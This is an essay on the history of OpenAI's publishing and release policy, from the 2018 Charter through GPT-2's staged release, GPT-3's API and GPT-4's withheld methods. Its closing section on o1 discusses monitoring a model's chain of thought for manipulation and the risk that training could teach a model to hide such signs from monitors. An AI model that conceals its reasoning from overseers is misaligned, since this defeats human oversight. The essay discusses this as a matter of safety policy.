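In the Charter's section on cooperation, OpenAI committed itself to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to AGI. At the time this included publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. Because it had forecast this change, publishing less later would not break any promise. The only reasons it gave were safety and security,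 although its leaders had spent months discussing Google's computers and their own lack of money.

| | Founding promises, December 2015 | Charter, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI would spread | AI itself, as widely as possible | The benefits of AGI |
| Research | Strong encouragement to publish | Most of it published for now, less expected later |
| Patents | Shared with the world | No mention |
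| Money | Little spending expected for several years | "Substantial resources" needed |

Nine days after the Charter came out, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached it to his evidence to a committee of the US Congress. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued publicly for caution. He said that an AI technique that diagnoses tumours from X-rays can also aid surveillance, and that ordinary controls don't work well on software that spreads easily and runs on standard computers. He concluded that developers should "think twice" before releasing something that others could easily misuse, and should look at their own work as an attacker would. One of his examples was deepfakes, videos that put a real person's face on somebody else's body.

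Clark worried about AI because it ran on standard hardware, while Karpathy had told Musk that ideas were harmless without enormous hardware. Both could be right, since deepfakes are much easier to make than AGI. But fear of deepfakes is a reason to hold back particular tools that any criminal could use, while fear that a rich rival will reach AGI is a reason to hold back general methods, including ones that are no use to a criminal.

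### Whether OpenAI changed its mind

The founders never intended to publish everything regardless of danger. In October 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk form the start of a safety board, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to The Verge. In November he followed up with the plan for board consent. So when he told Levy in December that everything would be available to everyone, he had already discussed exceptions privately.

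The exceptions to openness did grow. In 2015 Altman wanted somebody to be able to block a particular dangerous release. By January 2016 Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less of its science in general, and in 2018 OpenAI put a similar expectation in its Charter. Only six weeks separated Altman's plan from Sutskever's, so two years of experience can't explain the difference between them. The private policy on publishing was largely in place by the time OpenAI was a month old.

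The leaders did change their minds about compute. The plan of January 2016 was meant to keep dangerous knowledge from reckless people, so it would have made sense even if ideas had remained more important than hardware. The discoveries of 2017 gave OpenAI two more reasons to be secretive, neither of which depends on AI being dangerous. It needed investors, who would want something to sell, and its published work was probably most useful to richer rivals.

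Beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive probably mattered too, since Sutskever had tied secrecy to getting closer to AGI. In January 2018 Brockman said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. On 23 April Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who kept in touch with OpenAI for him, reported from a conversation with Altman that the Dota program had improved so sharply that people inside OpenAI were apparently worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her report is second-hand and dates from two weeks after the Charter, so it can't show why OpenAI wrote the Charter's sentence on publishing, but it suggests that at least some staff thought Sutskever's condition for secrecy was beginning to apply.

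Neither Sutskever nor the Charter specified how close to AGI OpenAI should get before becoming less open, or who would decide that a piece of research was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI was still publishing most of its work in April 2018, which could mean that it was waiting until its research became dangerous or that it did not yet have anything worth selling.

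## GPT-2, the first model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and said it would not release the full version. It published a paper about the model and released a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it released larger versions, until anyone could download the full model.

### A program that continues text

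Given the start of a sentence, GPT-2 estimates how likely each possible word is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. To filter out junk, OpenAI used only pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had rated well. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and learned from more than ten times as much data.

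A program that predicts the text of web pages well has to pick up other skills. If a page gives an English sentence and then its French translation, knowing some French helps the program guess what comes next. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on several such skills without training it for any of them. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 per cent, compared with a previous record of 63.7 per cent and human scores above 92 per cent. It was still far behind specialised systems at translating and summarising, but OpenAI expected it to improve with more data and compute.

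GPT-2's writing drew more attention than its test scores. It could often continue an invented opening in the same style for a page or more. When the subject was common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did much worse on technical subjects, repeated itself, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

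In February 2019, OpenAI released the GPT-2 paper, a version of the model with 124 million parameters, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. Publishing the science while holding back the full model was nearly the reverse of the position Sutskever took in 2016, when he was content to share the fruits of AI but not the science.

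OpenAI's immediate reason for holding back GPT-2 was that it worried people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed fake news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam, and phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

OpenAI's other reason was longer-term. It believed that AI researchers would "eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms", as biologists and computer security experts already had. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also quoted its Charter's warning that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of these concerns, which it expected to grow.

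The announcement doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or the control problem, although Sutskever was one of the seven people who signed it. OpenAI feared only what people might deliberately do with GPT-2, and the misuses it had in mind were rather petty.

If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to prevent misuse, the decision was a mistake unless the model could have done real harm. A fairly harmless model was a good choice if the aim was to practise holding back a model, because little would go wrong if the procedure failed. But people who mistake such practice for a response to real danger may ignore the next warning.

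OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, giving everyone more time to discuss the consequences. It also acknowledged that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could restrict them without slowing the whole field.

### Releasing the model in steps

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release and a plan to share the larger versions privately with chosen researchers.

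| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on its experience and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and a note on the model's biases |

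(OpenAI first counted the three smaller versions as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large AI models, said the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help the model needed, what people wanted it for and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. It judged the 355-million-parameter version more prone to misuse than the smallest one but much less so than the full model. Many other organisations could already train a similar model.

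By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was examining bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that outside testers chosen by a developer may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering, and proposed that a neutral board choose them instead.

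A laboratory that holds a model back needs others to do the same. Shevlane writes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers control what they produce, that "staged release depends upon coordination". OpenAI got some cooperation. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of theirs. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Others had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its release schedule anyway, because it wanted to give developers of future systems a complete "test case".

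### How convincing readers found it

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain ran an early test of GPT-2 using a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They gave the story's first two paragraphs to the version of the model then public and had it write 20 continuations. They kept the three most convincing, reasoning that a real propagandist would also throw away the nonsense. In one of the three, GPT-2 named a real congressman as chairman of a committee that doesn't exist.

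Each of 500 people read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either one of the fakes or the rest of the real story. According to Majalla's *Not Your Father’s Bots*, a reprint of Kreps and McCain's article, 83 per cent found the real story credible, compared with 58 to 72 per cent for the fakes. About a quarter of those who read the real story said they would share it online, as did a similar proportion of those who read the least credible fake. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could spot errors of fact or grammar and still conclude that a story was authentic. Kreps and McCain approved of OpenAI's delay.

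These numbers slightly overstate GPT-2's ability, because every reader first read two paragraphs of real reporting and a person had chosen the best 3 of GPT-2's 20 attempts. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 125 people, so each percentage could be off by seven or eight points.

Before the final release, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had already released the 774-million version in August, and the gain over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can make several small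 increases without having to justify the total.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported a fuller set of experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2022). Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI and had signed the GPT-2 announcement. In the North Korea test, readers found the smallest model's text much less credible than the Times story, but the medium and large models' text about as credible.

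The researchers then tested whether news stories could change people's opinions about immigration. Each reader saw a story from the Huffington Post, Fox News or the Associated Press, either in the original, in a GPT-2 version, or in a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer. None of the stories changed readers' attitudes. Kreps and colleagues concluded that credible stories do not necessarily persuade, at least on the topics they studied. This makes GPT-2 look less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, although some propaganda aims instead to harden people's opinions or to make them distrust everything they read.

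### Detectors and the argument over Grover

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if software could reliably recognise its writing. OpenAI's first detector looked only at how often words and pairs of words appeared. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI and its partners reported that the detector was right about 93 per cent of the time on text from the full model when GPT-2 picked each word from its 40 likeliest candidates, but 74 per cent when it could pick any word. A forger could therefore escape detection more often by changing one setting.

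The detector that OpenAI published in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a program, and the detector mislabelled 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. More than four in five of the flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be right between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, the detector would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones on the same website.

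Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, thought that the best defence against machine-written fake news was a strong generator. In May 2019 they described Grover, a GPT-2-style model that wrote fake news, and found that a detector made from Grover recognised its articles with 92 per cent accuracy, better than detectors made from other models. The idea is that a model is well suited to recognising patterns in its own output. If this is true in general, a laboratory that withholds a generator also withholds the best tool for detecting what it writes.

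OpenAI's best detector of GPT-2's writing was based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that reads text in both directions at once and isn't designed to write any. It did better than a detector based on a GPT-2 model of similar size. If a detector doesn't have to be built from the generator, defenders mainly need a large supply of the generator's output, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling setting in May.

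Neither result settles the question, because an attacker can fine-tune a model before using it. OpenAI found that fine-tuning made a model's text harder to detect, and researchers who have only samples from the original model can't study this effect very well. In November, OpenAI moved somewhat towards the Grover researchers' position when it said it was releasing the full model to help people detect its output. It also released its detector, while admitting that this would help forgers evade it.

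### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also watched online forums where people might plan to misuse GPT-2. The *Release Strategies* report found discussion of misuse but no direct evidence of it, and the discussion had declined by the time of the May release. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI and its partners thought press coverage had prompted much of the interest.

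In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code or instructions to do it. Searching forums would be unlikely to reveal a government's propaganda unit, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Its monitoring also couldn't show what people would do with the full model, which the public didn't yet have.

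To test whether extremists could misuse GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each version then produced propaganda for its ideology. OpenAI therefore released the full model knowing that extremists could adapt it. It argued that the model's text was only slightly more convincing than what people could already generate, that nobody seemed to be misusing GPT-2, and that determined people could build their own.

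### The students who rebuilt it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800, mostly in April and May. Google had lent him the hardware through a free programme for researchers, and the people running it usually gave him more computing power when he told them he was running short. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

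His copy was much worse than the original. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his model's perplexity was 43.8 on one standard test and 202 on another, compared with 18.7 and 36.5 for GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but the paper didn't give every detail of the training, so he had to guess at some of the settings and at how OpenAI had prepared the data. Krakovna had warned about this problem in 2016. In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to "rookie mistakes" in his first evaluation and doubted that his model wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest one.

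Leahy decided not to release his copy, partly because he thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. His main reason had little to do with its quality. *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post about his change of mind, recounts that he came to think researchers needed shared habits of caution before anyone built something truly dangerous. This was also OpenAI's second reason for withholding GPT-2, and it persuaded Leahy, who had been about to undo that decision.

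Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came to the opposite conclusion. After OpenAI's August release, they trained and published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, with similar perplexities on most tests, though they had no experience with language models. They adapted much of their code from Grover. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, estimates that the computing was worth about $50,000, which Google had again supplied for free. They argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that since it wasn't, releasing a copy would help people defend themselves against such models.

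Both projects needed free computing from Google, OpenAI's main rival. The Brown students succeeded partly because the Grover researchers had published code, while withholding their own largest model. OpenAI could therefore keep GPT-2 secret only if everyone else in the field also withheld work that could help replicate it.

Training GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) described how Karpathy's software could train the smallest version. In January 2026 Karpathy said he could train a model as good as the full GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, as quoted in gu-log's blog post *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). The post puts OpenAI's original cost at $43,000.

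### Publicity, reproducibility and exaggeration

Many people remember GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release". The press used that phrase, but OpenAI's announcement didn't. When the full model came out, The Next Web was already mocking the phrase in its headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The joke was still around in April 2026, when surprisetalk (2026) posted an old Slate article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, on a programmers' forum and an anonymous commenter listed GPT-2 among the company's overhyped announcements.

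Some people suspected that OpenAI had called its model dangerous to make it sound impressive. The announcement did work as publicity, and like the November post, it ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. In 2016 Sutskever had valued openness mainly because it helped with recruitment, but announcing a secret could attract people too. Still, a company interested only in publicity had no need to commission nine months of tests and publish results that made its model look less threatening. OpenAI also gave away the full model in the year it set up its for-profit subsidiary, so it doesn't seem to have been protecting a product.

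The complaint about reproducibility is harder to answer. Until November, OpenAI's partners were the only outsiders who could check its claims about the full model. The Brown team couldn't tell whether its data matched OpenAI's, and tried several times to reach OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers without success. OpenAI offered smaller models, samples and part of the data, and it helped Leahy measure his copy. That was enough for research on detection, but not for repeating the original work.

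On the evidence from 2019, the dangers were somewhat exaggerated. GPT-2 could produce believable fake news with human help, but researchers found no campaign that used it, and its stories didn't change readers' minds about immigration. But OpenAI had said in February that it might be wrong, and it released more as the evidence came in. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported the Brown students' view that building this kind of software didn't require an elite laboratory. If they were right, the delay could not have prevented much harm even if GPT-2 had been more dangerous.

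### What OpenAI's staff have said since

After leaving OpenAI, Irene Solaiman, who led the *Release Strategies* report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that staged release had caused debate but that some experts still recommended it. But staged release can fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

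Clark, who had left to help found the AI company Anthropic, was more critical of his earlier judgement. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quoted an essay in which he compared forecasting AI's dangers to predicting the stock market, where people can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. He thought he and his colleagues were poor at judging when the harms would come and how severe they would be. He called this "a big problem" for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still agreed with one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the effects and progress of AI more systematically.

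In March 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, a laboratory could prepare only by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). He said that the caution had not depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommended.

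The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified the decision by citing spam, fake news and the need to practise. Its method was to release a little, watch what happened and then release more, which makes sense only if there is time to watch. But the documents don't entirely rule out OpenAI's later account. The staff who wanted to practise on GPT-2 were preparing for a future development, and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how suddenly they expected it.

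## From paid access to unpublished methods, 2020 to 2024

GPT-2 was the last of OpenAI's leading language models that anyone could download. OpenAI described GPT-3, the next model, in a detailed paper but offered it only as a service. By 2023 OpenAI had stopped publishing how it built its best models, and in 2024 it began to hide some of the text they generated.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and moved most of its staff there. It gave the cost of compute as the reason, writing that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

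Donations had fallen far short of that. Despite the $1 billion in pledges, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's 2024 post about him. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many rival corporate laboratories didn't have to pay market rates for server time because they belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses.

OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion, and some critics thought the profits were limited in name only. Sutskever later compared a stake in OpenAI to a bond, because the company would owe investors nothing more once it had paid them the agreed amount. The non-profit's board controlled the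 company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The new structure did not in itself end any kind of openness, but OpenAI now had investors. In 2015, Altman had said he hoped to collaborate widely because OpenAI had no duty to shareholders. The investors agreed in writing that the Charter came first, but they still hoped for a return, which is hard to earn by selling something that anyone can download.

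In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In a post about the deal, quoted by TechTalks, OpenAI wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. In October Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised, according to Vanian (2019). OpenAI launched a product in June 2020.

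### GPT-3 as a service

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's text.

Rivals could learn a lot from the paper. The researchers gave the number of layers in the network and many of the training settings, and charted how much compute each of several model sizes had used. They listed five sources of text and the share each contributed, from filtered web pages (60 per cent) down to Wikipedia (3 per cent), but described two of the sources only as collections of books from the internet. They even reported a bug that had left some test material in the training data, which they hadn't fixed because retraining the model would have cost too much.

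In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The service started as a private trial, free for two months.

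OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models. Selling the technology would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used them, but small businesses could use the API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing who had access to the API, which it could not do after releasing a model.

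The point about size explains why OpenAI offered a service, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have offered the service and released the weights too. The other reasons do explain this, because a competitor with the weights could have undercut OpenAI's prices, and a spammer with the weights could have ignored its rules.

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its best language models but continued to publish its research. Its stated reasons were money and present misuse, such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns. It mentioned AGI mainly as the goal the income would help fund, and did not mention superintelligence.

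On 22 September 2020 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a GPT-3 licence in different words. Microsoft (2020) wrote that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, without using the word "exclusive", and stressed that other customers could still send text to the model through the API. No other company could get Microsoft's deal.

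### What a host can do

A developer that hosts a model can charge for every use, but someone who has downloaded a model pays only for the hardware and electricity to run it.

Hosting the model also let OpenAI refuse customers. In 2020 it reviewed each application before launch, considering its risks, how people might misuse it and who would use it. OpenAI was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and considered an application safer if it limited the length of the output or kept a person involved.

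Hosting also lets a developer act against abuse discovered after launch. In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. But hackers who lose their accounts can switch to another developer's downloadable model, so cutting them off achieves most when the hosted model is much better than anything they could download.

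The API let OpenAI give its strongest model to a few people and add more as it learned. Each step of GPT-2's staged release, by contrast, had gone to everybody. OpenAI could also improve the model without customers having to do anything, although those who relied on the old model's behaviour might not welcome the change.

### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this way of releasing AI a name and a theory. Shevlane thought debates about publishing AI research had focused too much on which information to share. A model's weights are information that people can copy and inspect, but they are also a tool that a computer can use to write an essay. A developer that hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

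Sharing only some information works well for facts, as when a government reveals how many warheads it has but keeps other details secret. Shevlane thought it worked badly for instructions, because any instructions that help people do good can also help them do harm. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not use it until they found a substitute for that code online, which then gave them full use of the model.

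He made a similar criticism of GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at everything and not just at fake news.

Shevlane thought a developer needed two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a system and for what. OpenAI generally allowed people to use GPT-3 to extract keywords from a passage, banned them from using it for spam, and judged proposals involving social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. For example, a host can make it harder to train a new model on GPT-3's answers by limiting how many questions each customer asks.

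He acknowledged the criticism that this gives power to developers, who may care most about sales. He replied that open release lets each person use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. To have that say, the public would need institutions that set rules for developers, and open release undermines such institutions because people no longer have to go through the developer to use the technology.

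He also doubted that powerless people gain most when a technology spreads. When handcuffs become widely available, the police find it easier to make arrests, but ordinary people don't gain the power to arrest anyone. Similarly, employees can't just start using AI surveillance software on their bosses.

This is a strong reply to Musk's hope that giving everyone AI would spread power, but it only holds if someone supervises the developer. Shevlane suggested that governments might set standards for access, or that an independent body might host many developers' models and decide who could use them. In 2020 OpenAI made its own rules for GPT-3. Without outside supervision, a company that hosts a very powerful AI has much the same kind of control that OpenAI's founders feared Google would have.

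*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper introducing a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, argued that independent evaluation becomes impossible when a few companies train the large models and restrict access to them. GPT-3 was the only larger model of its type that the public could use, but researchers had to pay for it and could not see its training data. Shevlane thought a host could solve part of this problem by running researchers' tests on the model and sending back the results, though he was describing a possibility rather than what developers were doing.

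### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented many test results, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. The report also described the model's risks at length.

OpenAI used two sentences to describe how it had built GPT-4. GPT-4 was a transformer, the same broad type of neural network as GPT-3, and had learned to predict text using public and licensed data. OpenAI had then trained it further using people's feedback on its answers. It gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of compute, how it had put together the data, the training method, "or similar".

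| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Training data | Five named sources and the share of each | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Amount of text used in training | 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | Withheld |
| Compute | Charted for each size of model | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |

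OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute even when it wanted to show off a method that relied on it. The method predicted GPT-4's performance with the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, where *L* is a model's error in predicting text and *C* is the compute used to train it. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from much smaller models, and the prediction was very accurate. But its graph set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed every other model's compute as a fraction of that, so readers could see that the method worked without learning how much compute OpenAI had used.

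OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Its Charter had cited only safety and security as reasons to publish less. OpenAI planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing the competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness.

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the methods behind its best models but continued to disclose what they could do. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out almost all the details needed to understand the model's design. It speculated that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input, reasoning that a single enormous ordinary network would have needed about 60 times as much text as OpenAI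 had when it trained GPT-3.

### "Flat out, we were wrong"

The day after the launch, the journalist James Vincent published an interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever told him that both reasons for secrecy were "self evident". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of greater harm.

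Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He believed AGI was going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent" and said it therefore made no sense to open-source it. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's methods secret in March 2023 mainly because of rivals, but he gave the power of future AI as the reason he didn't expect the company to return to openness. His admission of error suggests that he changed his mind more recently than his January 2016 email does, though the public did not see that email until a year after the interview.

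In April 2023 he explained himself more fully in a talk at Stanford, which Stanford eCorner transcribed. He said the founders had wanted to open-source AI to prevent concentration of power. He said commercial incentives now weighed against this, as did the longer-term danger of giving away, for example, an AI that could set up and run a biology laboratory by itself. He thought open-sourcing was "a great thing" for weak models but would become "obviously irresponsible" at some level of ability. He didn't specify the level and allowed that people could disagree about it.

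The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for that reason or because it needed money. Sutskever answered that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said.

His long-term argument had also changed. In 2016 he was summarising Alexander's fear of a hard takeoff, but by 2023 he was relying on how capable AI would become, whatever the speed. His case for secrecy therefore depended less on a sudden jump, but it rested on a threshold that nobody had defined.

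Vincent also raised the possibility that OpenAI was withholding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, because "training data is technology". He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

### What outsiders could no longer check

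Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, understood the business decision but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when GPT-4 went wrong. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that outside study of models helps people develop safeguards, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access to its systems.

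Secrecy about data also makes test scores harder to trust, because a model may do well on an exam if it saw the questions in training. OpenAI ran each exam again without the questions GPT-4 had seen and reported the lower of the two scores. It also left out results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. These were sensible precautions, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat them.

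The complaint that outsiders couldn't rebuild GPT-4 is weaker. Sutskever pointed out at Stanford that universities could no longer compete in cutting-edge AI because of the cost. Few academics could have used the full method, and the organisations that could were mostly OpenAI's rivals. But a description of the training data would have helped critics who had no supercomputer.

Researchers who use hosted models as scientific instruments have also faced practical problems. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, warned that a provider may change a model's behaviour, raise its price or discontinue it before a study is published. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found access or licensing problems in 28.7 per cent of the 2023 papers it examined and 49.6 per cent of those from 2024, and linked the increase to the spread of closed models.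 Some of those problems were only missing licences on the researchers' own files, so the figures probably overstate the effect of closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concluded that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or tries to explain how they work.

Giving researchers better access would meet some of these objections without releasing the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) judged that existing APIs did not give outsiders deep enough access for much important research. It cited work showing that tests based only on a model's answers can be misleading. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended special access for academics, but noted that there were no standard rules for granting it and that well-known universities might get most of it.

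Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy specialist at a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, but she worried about the concentration of power in AI. She told Vincent that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions. She wanted common standards and independent scrutiny of what companies release, much like what Shevlane had said structured access would need.

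### The hidden reasoning of o1

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observed that OpenAI scattered its descriptions of its later models across launch posts, web pages and reports on safety tests. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing, called its chain of thought, before it answers. On a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on average with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

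Users could not read the chain of thought, only a summary written by a model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had weighed factors including user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning.

The argument about monitoring concerned the control problem. If o1's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, OpenAI can read it for signs that the model is, for example, trying to manipulate a user. But training the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable might teach it to leave out those signs. OpenAI therefore chose not to train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. OpenAI was worried here about what the model might do to people, whereas it had withheld GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of concern about what people might do with them.

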